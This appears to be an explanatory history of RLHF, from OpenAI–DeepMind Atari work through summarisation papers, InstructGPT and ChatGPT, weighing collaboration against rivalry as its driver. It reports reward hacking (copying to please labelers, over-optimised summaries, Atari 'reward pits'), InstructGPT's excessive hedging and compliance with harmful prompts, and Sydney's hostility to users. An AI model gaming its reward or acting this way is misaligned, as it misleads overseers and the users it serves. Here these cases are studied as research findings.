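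The style tasks needed very little feedback. After 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the new model's continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time for happiness and 86 percent for description. Using 20,000 comparisons gave no clear improvement. The researchers also trained a model to score highly with an automatic classifier that recognised positive product reviews. Labelers preferred the happiness model trained on human comparisons to this one 77 percent of the time.

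After 60,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles. The researchers found these results worryingly good, and when they checked, they saw that the model was mostly copying. It copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit and 98 percent of the time on news. Labelers slightly preferred an even simpler method, copying the first three sentences of the text.

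The model's copying was at least selective. It began 28 percent of its Reddit summaries with the first three words of the post, but almost never did so if the post opened with a word like "hi" or "hey".

The one advantage of copying is that a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The table compares the copying model, which went straight to RL, with two models that first learned to imitate human summaries. The researchers judged the accuracy of 30 summaries from each model on each dataset.

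| Training | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news | Labelers preferred the RL-only model, Reddit | Labelers preferred the RL-only model, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 80% | 74% |

The other two models paraphrased more but often got facts wrong, such as by swapping people's names. Accuracy can't fully explain the labelers' preference for copied text, though, because they also preferred it to summaries by human writers. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked only whether a summary was copied, as a quick test of accuracy. The reward model then learned to favor copying too. As with the robot that only appeared to grasp an object in 2017, people rewarded something other than what the researchers wanted.

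The researchers blamed the way they had collected the feedback. As in 2017, people judged outputs while the model was learning, so Scale had to return answers quickly, and the researchers often discovered bad labeling only after training had finished. It also made the software complicated, since a bug in one part stopped everything. On summaries, continuous feedback gave better results than collecting all the comparisons at the start. But the researchers decided to work in batches in future. They would collect comparisons, train a reward model, train the policy with the reward model frozen, and then repeat.

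The switch to batches was significant because agents in the Atari experiments had found and exploited the mistakes of a frozen reward model. With batches, nobody corrects the reward model until the next round, which makes the KL penalty more important.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards the outputs that people liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had ended. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop a run, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop the production line.

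### Better labels and better summaries, 2020

The follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), focused on the labeling problem. It dropped the style tasks and trained only on Reddit posts, where copying the opening sentences gives a poor summary. It also used larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and a design like GPT-3's, and applied supervised fine-tuning before RL.

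The researchers hired labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, and paid them by the hour. New labelers went through paid training, in which they were sometimes shown immediately which summary the researchers had chosen, and why. After training, they could ask questions in a shared chat room and occasionally discussed disagreements with the researchers by video call. The researchers dismissed the worst labelers. They also asked labelers to write down what they understood from each summary before reading the post, because someone who has read the post may miss ambiguities in the summary.

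On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Choosing at random between the two options would give 50 percent agreement. The disagreement among researchers, as well as between them and the labelers, suggests that people differ about what makes a good summary.

OpenAI released the final dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the one written by the post's author. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback won 61 percent of the time, while a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries won 43 percent of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model with human feedback did even better, partly because it wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, it won about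 65 percent of the time. It also wrote good summaries of news articles, although it had never trained on any.

These results don't show that comparing summaries is a better use of people's time than writing them. The labelers had spent thousands of hours on comparisons, and the researchers could not afford to have them spend as long writing high-quality summaries for a model to imitate. The supervised model instead learned from summaries that Reddit users had written. Training was also expensive, with the RL stage for the larger model taking about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day).

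The researchers also tested what happens when a model optimises the reward model's score too hard. They trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model, using different KL penalties. With a strong penalty, the policy stayed close to the starting model and people liked its summaries more than before. As the penalty got weaker, the predicted quality kept rising but people's actual preference for the summaries fell, and eventually a higher score from the reward model meant a worse summary.

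The most heavily optimised policy reached a KL divergence of about 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the two main models. One Reddit user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest". Its summaries of other posts used nearly the same words, including "stubbornly" and "postponees" for a landlord and an employee, and many ended with "pls halp". The summaries still showed roughly what the posts were about, but in a style no labeler would have chosen.

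This is the same kind of reward hacking that occurred in the Atari experiments. The reward model worked well within its usual range. The larger version, for instance, could tell a correct summary from one in which the researchers had swapped people's roles in 97 percent of cases. But it had some biases that a policy could exploit, such as a bias toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 63 percent of the time, while human judges preferred it 76 percent of the time.

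### InstructGPT, 2022

With InstructGPT, OpenAI extended the method from summarising, a single task with a fairly clear purpose, to almost anything its customers might ask. Developers could already pay to use GPT-3 through an online interface called an API, but the model did not reliably follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of InstructGPT with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, the last being the full size of GPT-3.

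Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. Few people had sent instructions to GPT-3, so labelers wrote some to train the very first models. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked the model to generate text, such as a story. About 18 percent asked for classification or answers to questions, the kinds of task that most public datasets covered.

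About 40 contractors did the labeling, after taking a test of how well they recognised sensitive or harmful content. They wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for the supervised stage. For the reward model, they ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so this method produced comparisons far faster than showing two answers at a time. The RL stage used another 31,000 prompts and needed no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers.

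Labelers preferred the full-size InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. The comparison with GPT-3 slightly overstates the method's benefit, because GPT-3 had never learned to treat a prompt as an instruction. To give GPT-3 a better chance, Lowe and a colleague each spent an hour looking for the best introductory text to put before the prompts. GPT-3 did better with the best text they found, but labelers still preferred the full-size InstructGPT 71 percent of the time.

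Some of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning alone. The full-size model trained only to imitate labelers' answers did better than GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given the introductory text. RL added a substantial gain, since labelers preferred InstructGPT to this supervised model about 73 percent of the time. Labelers who had taken no part in training preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

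Results on other measures were more mixed. When asked to work from a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. When a prompt asked for respectful language, it produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without such a request it was no better, and when a prompt asked for toxic text, it was much worse. The researchers found no improvement on tests of social bias.

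InstructGPT's tendency to write toxic text follows from the priorities the researchers set. During training, they told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, labelers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers really cared about these. Ouyang and colleagues called the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation and planned to work on refusals later.

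The RL stage also made the model worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes with making a model do what people want. They worried that a high tax would discourage developers from using such methods.

A stronger KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to its original abilities, did not fully solve the problem and lowered the reward considerably. It worked better to mix some of the original pretraining into the RL stage. The full objective was then

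$$\mathbb{E}\left[ r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi(z)\big]$$

The first part is the reward with its KL penalty. In the second part, $z$ is ordinary text from the pretraining data, and the term is larger if the model still predicts that text well. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much this term counts. With this addition, the model recovered most of what it had lost and beat GPT-3 on one test of common sense, but it still trailed GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation. Labelers liked its answers about as much as before.

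The method took much less computation than building the original model. Ouyang and colleagues measured this in petaflop/s-days, each equal to the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second for 24 hours. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning of the full-size model took 4.9, and the RL stage took 60, less than 2 percent of the computation used for pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for what its customers wanted, OpenAI would gain more by spending on this kind of training than by building larger models.

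OpenAI's researchers were careful to say whose preferences the model had learned. The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. They followed instructions the researchers had written, and judged responses to prompts from customers, most of whom OpenAI had let in from a waiting list. Most comparisons were judged by only one labeler, so the researchers often couldn't tell where people disagreed.

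One of InstructGPT's faults was excessive hedging. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, and listed several. The researchers suspect this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain matters. Labelers may have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model would have learned to favour them too.

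Not every model called InstructGPT was trained with RLHF. The early versions that customers tried had learned only from example answers. A reply under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* describes two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, as the products of supervised training and RLHF respectively. The release of a model that followed instructions therefore doesn't by itself show when OpenAI began using RLHF commercially.

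### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a short announcement and no research paper. According to the announcement, OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method as InstructGPT, including supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and PPO, but collected the data slightly differently. It also started from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022.

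The main difference from InstructGPT was that ChatGPT learned from conversations. For the supervised stage, people OpenAI called AI trainers wrote dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant. They could consult a model's suggestions when writing the assistant's part. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT data, converted into the same format.

To train the reward model, OpenAI used conversations between trainers and the chatbot. It picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. The ranking therefore depended on the earlier conversation as well as the latest question. OpenAI repeated the process several times, so later rounds of feedback could correct faults that had appeared in earlier ones.

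OpenAI said the dialogue format let ChatGPT answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge false premises and refuse inappropriate requests. InstructGPT had been weak on the last two. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, for example, it offered several theories instead of challenging the premise.

According to OpenAI's announcement, ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough and partly because of over-optimization. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen both problems in their summaries. OpenAI also acknowledged that the RL stage had no source of truth, so ChatGPT could write convincing statements that were wrong. OpenAI did not disclose the size of the model, the number of trainers or the number of comparisons.

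## The case that collaboration produced the method

The method behind ChatGPT began as published work by two laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind. The case for crediting their collaboration begins in 2017, when both wanted AI systems to do what people intend and each had only a few researchers working on it. They pooled those researchers, published their findings straight away and hoped that others would copy the method. On this view, without the partnership, the first convincing demonstration would have come later, or one laboratory would have kept it to itself.

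### What the participants said

The people involved said much of this at the time. In July 2017 Wiblin asked Amodei how AI developers could avoid an arms race in which they neglected safety, and remarked that OpenAI seemed to be collaborating a lot with DeepMind. Amodei answered that the work was "in part motivated by the idea of the orgs working together". He said it helped that he and some of DeepMind's founders had known each other for a while. They all thought about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) and considered its safety important. He argued that friends who work together have less reason to fear one another and can resolve their disagreements. He hoped the same approach would work with many more organizations, but said it would not be easy.

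Part of Amodei's job was to encourage AI organizations to work together. OpenAI's safety team spent some of its time on this, and he believed these efforts had made things happen that otherwise would not have. He even suggested that listeners apply to DeepMind's safety team as well as his own.

DeepMind gave a similar reason for working with OpenAI. In their June 2017 announcement, Leike and colleagues wrote that safety research "needs to be open and collaborative" so that good practice spreads as widely as possible. They described the paper as the first result of an ongoing collaboration. A day later, OpenAI wrote that the two organizations planned to keep collaborating on long-term safety. In the paper, Christiano and colleagues thank both employers for "supporting and encouraging this collaboration".

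Announcements like these also make a company look responsible, which makes them somewhat weaker evidence. Amodei's remark is more credible because he said only "in part" and described another motive in the same interview. Many of his colleagues at OpenAI doubted that anyone could do useful safety work yet, and he wanted the paper to show them a concrete example. He would have had this motive even if DeepMind had not existed. The paper persuaded some colleagues, but others replied that it was just machine learning and that they couldn't see the connection to AGI.

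### Who did what

Leike and colleagues list three researchers at DeepMind (Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg) and three at OpenAI (Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown). Brown's affiliation is slightly unclear because the paper's arXiv title page gives an employer for everyone but him, though Amodei also described him as working at OpenAI. Legg was one of DeepMind's founders, so the project had support at the top of the company.

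The paper has no breakdown of who did what, so the equal number of names doesn't show that the work was shared equally. In machine learning, the first author has usually done the most work and the last has often supervised. Christiano was first and Amodei last, and both were at OpenAI. Amodei referred to it in passing as a paper "that Paul and I wrote", though he named all six authors when he described it properly.

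Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* supports the same conclusion. He recalls that he expected the project to have a large impact and that Amodei talked him out of using simulated feedback. He mentions DeepMind only later, as the place Geoffrey Irving left for. Christiano was summarising his own involvement in a few paragraphs, so the omission doesn't prove that DeepMind did little. But two people at OpenAI did settle the one big design choice for which there is a first-hand account.

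The closest thing to DeepMind's account of the collaboration seems to be its announcement, in which Leike, Martic and Legg explain how the system works but not who built which part.

DeepMind appears to have brought relevant experience. Leike had co-written a 2016 workshop paper about agents that are penalized each time they observe their rewards, a problem similar to that of expensive human feedback. Christiano and colleagues cite it when they discuss better ways to choose questions. Viktoriya Krakovna and Pedro Ortega, from DeepMind's safety group, read drafts of their paper, as did Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, who had published a method for learning rewards from people's scores the year before.

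The partnership also worked fast. Filan says in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that Leike spent four years at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in early 2021, so he probably started at DeepMind around the beginning of 2017. Christiano went full-time at OpenAI in 2017, and the paper came out that June. Two researchers new to their jobs therefore had a result within about six months. Collaboration may explain the speed, but the project may also have been fairly easy once somebody decided to do it.

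### The second joint paper

The collaboration produced one more paper on the method, in November 2018, this time led by DeepMind. Four DeepMind researchers, including Ibarz, Leike and Legg, wrote it with Irving and Amodei of OpenAI. Christiano was not a coauthor.

They wanted to fix two weaknesses of learning from comparisons. An agent that starts by acting at random may never do anything worth preferring, so people have little chance to tell it what they want. Comparisons are also a slow way to communicate. Choosing between two clips conveys about one bit of information, and a person supplies only a few hundred bits an hour.

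Their solution was to add demonstrations, in the form of recordings of an expert game tester playing each game. Training then had four stages:

1. The agent learned to imitate the expert's play.
2. It played the game by itself, and a person or a program compared clips of the results. A reward model learned from these comparisons.
3. The agent practised on the recordings again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
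4. It trained in the game on the reward model's scores, while new comparisons kept coming in.

In some runs the researchers generated extra comparisons automatically, by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's and marking the expert's as better.

They tested this on nine Atari games. Six were from the 2017 paper, and they chose the other three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) because agents must explore a lot before finding any reward. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. On Qbert, an agent trained on demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than one trained on 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, and even a fifth of the recordings, usually a single episode of play, helped significantly.

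About 1,000 comparisons also helped the imitators outperform pure imitation on seven of the nine games and become better than human players at Pong and Enduro. Imitation alone can't surpass human players, since a perfect imitator would only match the player it copied. The main exception was Private Eye, where comparisons made the agent worse than a pure imitator unless the automatic ones were included.

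As in 2017, a program supplied most of the comparisons. Contractors did better than the program only on BeamRider, and clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers had expected people to be especially useful in games that require exploration, because a person can see which direction looks promising. People did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere, but this created "reward pits", where the agent collected reward for repeating pointless behaviour.

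DeepMind's contribution is easier to identify in this paper than in the first. The RL algorithm, deep Q-learning from demonstrations, came from earlier DeepMind work, as did the recordings. OpenAI's InstructGPT later used the same general order, with imitation first and comparisons afterwards, but it is hard to credit the joint paper with that. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had learned from human games before it trained with RL. The summariser that OpenAI's labelers liked best in 2019, from a team that Irving had started, was trained with RL without an imitation stage.

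### DeepMind's own plan, and the end of the joint work

In the same month, DeepMind, without OpenAI, published a long-term plan for the method. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses "reward modeling" to mean learning rewards from any kind of user feedback, not only comparisons. All six researchers were at DeepMind, one as an intern.

The plan assumes that a model can learn what users want accurately enough, and that judging a result is easier than producing it for many tasks. The second assumption fails for a yes-or-no question, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it, but Leike and colleagues argue that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation.

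Even if judging is easier, it may still be too hard for a person. Someone who trains an agent to write fantasy novels would have to read a whole novel to give one piece of feedback. Leike and colleagues therefore propose recursive reward modeling. People first train agents on simpler tasks, such as summarising a plot or checking grammar, and then use these agents to help them judge the novels. Agents trained this way can then help people judge the next, more capable agent.

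They explain why this might reach very difficult tasks with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed route is quick. Ordinary reward modeling resembles this kind of problem:

$$\exists x\; \varphi(x)$$

The agent looks for some behaviour $x$, and $\varphi(x)$ is true if the user approves of it. With one assistant, the problem becomes

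$$\exists x\; \forall y\; \varphi(x, y)$$

Here $y$ is the assistant's response to the behaviour, such as a criticism, and the agent needs a behaviour that the user still approves of whatever the response is. Each further layer of assistants adds another "there exists" or "for all". Almost any statement mathematicians care about takes a form like this, with finitely many layers, so the approach might in principle cover a very wide range of tasks.

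The analogy assumes that every layer works. Leike and colleagues say it is an open question whether small errors in one agent's help lead to larger errors in the next agent. They also warn that if the helpers overlook one aspect of a task, the new agent may handle that aspect in any way. They present the plan as a list of research questions and don't guarantee that it will work.

OpenAI's researchers influenced this plan, though none of them were authors. Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification, Christiano's idea of having people use AI assistants to train better assistants. The complexity analogy comes from Irving's work on debate, and two of the charts come from the joint Atari paper. In a 2023 interview with Filan, Leike, by then at OpenAI, listed debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling as examples of a single approach.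 He told Wiblin the same year that people need help from AI because they do not get better at judging AI systems as the systems improve.

The second Atari paper appears to be the last on RLHF that the two laboratories wrote together. OpenAI's language-model papers of 2019 and 2020 had no authors from DeepMind. Judging by its publications, the collaboration that both laboratories had called ongoing therefore lasted about 17 months.

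One plausible reason is that the work moved to systems that were harder to share. Anyone could download the Atari games and the robot simulator, but a joint project on the language model GPT-2 would have meant giving another company's staff access to an unreleased model. If this is right, the collaboration depended on RLHF being a research topic not tied to a product.

### Could OpenAI have done it alone?

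OpenAI had almost everything it needed for the 2017 experiments. Christiano had been writing about the idea since 2015, and the 2016 safety paper had suggested trying it on Atari. The seven games were the ones DeepMind had used in a 2013 paper, the robot tasks were in OpenAI's public toolkit, and the RL algorithms were in the published literature. The runs were cheap, and none of this required anything that DeepMind kept private.

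OpenAI was short of staff. In July 2017 Amodei said three or four people there were doing technical safety work, so three more authors would have roughly doubled the effort. A smaller team might have needed several more months or run fewer tests, perhaps leaving out the one in which feedback stopped early.

The joint paper probably also got more attention than one from OpenAI alone would have. Wired covered it under a headline about two giants of AI teaming up. Having a second well-known laboratory on the title page presumably helped Amodei, who was trying to convince sceptics that safety research was possible.

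But a delay of some months and a smaller audience don't show that collaboration produced the method. That claim needs stronger evidence, such as a crucial component that only DeepMind could supply or a failed attempt by OpenAI on its own, and Christiano's account contains neither. OpenAI also did the difficult work of moving the method to language models later without DeepMind, which counts against the claim. So cooperation was most likely a second goal that Amodei and others attached to a project OpenAI could have completed by itself. They valued cooperation as a way to build trust between laboratories that might otherwise race each other.

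DeepMind might also have developed the method alone. Leike was already interested in reward signals that take resources to obtain, and DeepMind's safety group later built a research programme around the method. It is less clear that DeepMind would have started in 2017, since all the known origins of this project are at OpenAI.

### Collaboration is not publication

The decision to collaborate was separate from the decision to publish, though the argument for collaboration gains much of its appeal from the fact that the two laboratories published their results. If they had worked together and kept the method private, only those two companies would have had it. If OpenAI had worked alone and published, every other developer would still have had the same equations and results. DeepMind's 2018 plan and OpenAI's summarisation papers were each published by one laboratory working alone.

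Publication mattered most to outsiders. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), for example, discusses both Atari papers and criticizes the 2017 method for needing thousands of labels and constant human supervision. It proposes learning a reward from demonstrations instead, so that the agent can outperform the demonstrator. The researchers could do all this from the published papers.

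Leike and colleagues treated openness and collaboration as one idea when they wrote in 2017 that research should be open and collaborative so that good practice would spread. Openness accounts for most of the spread, but collaboration also contributes because papers leave things out. Amodei told Wiblin that machine learning researchers have a lot of hidden knowledge that they tell each other but find hard to put in a paper. DeepMind's researchers had run the experiments themselves and knew what went wrong, which gave DeepMind an advantage over a laboratory that had only read about them.

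Publication also does not show that the laboratories were unusually generous, since both routinely published RL research, including work on problems where they competed directly. Amodei said he understood OpenAI's name to mean that everyone should share in the benefits of AI, and that it was a misunderstanding to think the name was about open source. Sharing the benefits of AI does not commit a laboratory to publishing its methods.

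Publishing also helped them hire. Amodei said that OpenAI was keen to interview PhD students with impressive first-author work, and that safety work most lacked strong machine learning researchers. Such researchers read papers, and many could choose between OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. OpenAI ended the research part of its announcement by inviting anyone interested in such problems to join its safety team.

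## The case that rivalry produced the method

A second explanation of RLHF starts from the competition between OpenAI and DeepMind and treats their joint work as a brief exception. The two laboratories were trying to build the same kind of AI and were competing for researchers. OpenAI's 2017 announcement of their joint paper invited readers to join its own safety team.

According to this argument, AI developers compete for users. If two language models are equally knowledgeable, people will choose the one that does what they ask, so a developer that can make its models follow instructions gains users, and its competitors have to match it or lose users. RLHF makes models follow instructions, so one developer had a strong reason to develop it and the others to copy it, whether or not they cared about safety.

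Every step of this argument depends on users, but in 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit with nothing to sell. For the early years, the argument has to rely instead on rivalry over talent, prestige or being first to build AGI.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, holds part of this view. In replies under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. But he attributed the method itself to researchers with safety motives rather than to a race, and thought they had developed it when companies focused on capabilities were not yet pursuing it.

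### A counterweight to Google

OpenAI was founded partly out of rivalry with Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". His message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's own posts.

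Both men repeated the point in court in 2026, when Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission went to trial. Musk testified that he had wanted "some sort of counterpoint" to Google (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). Altman said Google had seemed so far ahead that he almost didn't start OpenAI (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). The jury rejected Musk's suit that May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). People testify in their own interest, but these opponents agreed on this point, and they had written much the same thing years before they fell out.

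The competition was mostly over people at first. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Two months later, Musk wrote that without the best people in the world, OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind", which was causing him "extreme mental stress".

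Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* describes two more emails from the trial. In one, Musk suggested calling the new laboratory "Freemind", to contrast with DeepMind. In the other, from 2016, he told co-founder Ilya Sutskever that their competitors were playing the Super Bowl while OpenAI was playing the Puppy Bowl.

Rivalry is a good explanation for why there were two laboratories to write a joint paper. Without it, Christiano and Amodei would have had to work on the idea somewhere else, perhaps at Google, where Amodei had worked before.

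### Why rivals would write a paper together

The founders' rivalry with DeepMind does not explain why OpenAI's safety researchers shared a method with it. A laboratory that expects a method to help it win a race would normally keep the method from its main opponent. Proponents of the rivalry view could answer that OpenAI's leaders may not have thought the method would help them win, or that they may have seen cooperation as a way to compete.

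Sutskever's emails support the first answer. In June 2017, the month the joint paper came out, he sent Musk the first of a planned series of updates on OpenAI's research. He covered work on learning new games quickly, the video game Dota 2, a robotic hand, and self-play, in which agents improve by competing against each other. He called self-play a key path to AGI. He did not mention learning from human preferences, unless it was among the "few more cool smaller projects" he listed at the end.

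One update is weak evidence, but Sutskever's plan from the following month supports the same conclusion. He wrote that OpenAI needed the best AI results every year, more staff, 5,000 graphics processors instead of 600, and eventually an overwhelming hardware advantage. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 processors. The method in the joint paper was of little use in this contest because an Atari run needed only one processor.

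Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI's founders saw cooperation as good strategy. In November 2015 co-founder Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group, "looking to collaborate widely", and to talk about humanity winning rather than any one company. He added that this was probably the best way to become a leading research institution. In January 2016 Sutskever argued, and Musk agreed, that OpenAI could stop sharing its science as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

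These emails show that an organization can be open and cooperative for competitive reasons. But if rivalry can explain both sharing a method and hiding it, OpenAI's decision to share this one is not evidence for rivalry. Brockman was also writing about OpenAI's public image, a year and a half before the joint paper. Amodei, who worked on the paper, said he hoped that working together would make the laboratories less afraid of each other.

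The two labs remained suspicious of each other while their safety teams worked together, and the collaboration does not seem to have reassured OpenAI's leaders. In September 2017, three months after the paper, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, could create an "AGI dictatorship". The following January, Brockman claimed that Hassabis had originally created the Partnership on AI, an industry body meant to encourage cooperation, to "steal OpenAI's thunder".

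At about the same time, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. He added that if OpenAI kept doing open research, it might be helping Google "for free", because Google could easily copy any advance and use it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman, saying that Karpathy was exactly right. OpenAI nevertheless published a second paper on the method with DeepMind that November. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI developed the method to beat Google.

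### From research project to product, 2018–2022

OpenAI did need money, though, which gave it a reason to build products. Musk left its board in February 2018. The next month Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who kept Musk informed, told him that four or five large companies were interested in investing. Altman was considering capping their returns at 50 times their investment. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019.

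OpenAI argued at the 2026 trial that it had to go commercial to pay for its research, according to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI’s biggest breakup*. In *Musk vs. OpenAI trial begins with internal emails*, Jacobs reports the defence that the new structure was the only realistic way to finance the infrastructure OpenAI needed to compete with rivals such as Anthropic and Google. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, so it can't have been a reason for OpenAI's 2019 decision, but the emails leave little doubt that Google was.

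Rivalry also affected OpenAI's funding. Microsoft became its main backer, and Big Technology reports that Microsoft executives' emails show they were partly afraid of losing out to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. They were not convinced by OpenAI's larger ambitions, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI".

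None of this shows that OpenAI developed RLHF for language models in order to sell them. In his replies under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano says that he and his colleagues were doing it "before it was a big deal commercially". He has an interest in saying so, because he was answering the charge that his work had sped up AI by making it more profitable. But the dates support him. OpenAI published its first paper on RLHF for language models in September 2019 and only began selling access to GPT-3 through its API in June 2020.

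The commercial motive is much easier to see in the later work on InstructGPT. OpenAI trained the model on prompts from its own customers and told labelers to put helpfulness first. A research group with no customers would have had less reason to do either.

But a company with no competitors would also want its product to do what customers ask. Other developers did have large language models by then. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario Amodei mentions DeepMind's Gopher, Google's LaMDA and models from China, South Korea and Israel, and says it seems like "everyone has one nowadays". However, Gopher and LaMDA were not on sale, so OpenAI's customers could not have switched to them. OpenAI's wish to please its customers therefore explains InstructGPT better than rivalry does.

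### Did the method win users?

The rivalry argument also assumes that RLHF strongly affects whether people use a model. Habryka and Christiano disagreed about this soon after ChatGPT came out. Habryka saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano thought other changes mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users instead of offering it to developers, and had made it easy to try. Fortune noted that anyone could sign up and use it for free. People had also not realised how good language models had become since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was.

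Christiano expected that OpenAI could have achieved a very similar effect by training a model to imitate good conversations. Habryka replied that such training data would be harder to produce and give less control over details, such as stopping a chatbot from saying controversial things. He thought this had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought their biggest problem was that the models behind them were far weaker.

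Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of ChatGPT's effect than it first seemed. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion, which Christiano called totally unreasonable. But Habryka was counting all AI spending, including spending inside companies like Google and Microsoft, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023. Christiano said he would probably be happy to agree to an increase of 2 to 5 percent. They still disagreed about how much of the increase was due to RLHF.

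Habryka thought he had found a test in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing search engine got a chatbot that called itself Sydney and was sometimes hostile to users. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if so, Sydney showed what a company got from the next best method, and that the result was "economically unviable". Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, which this commenter said OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and the early 2022 version of LaMDA did not do, although they were also trained without RLHF. The case is weak evidence because it rests on a guess about Microsoft's methods.

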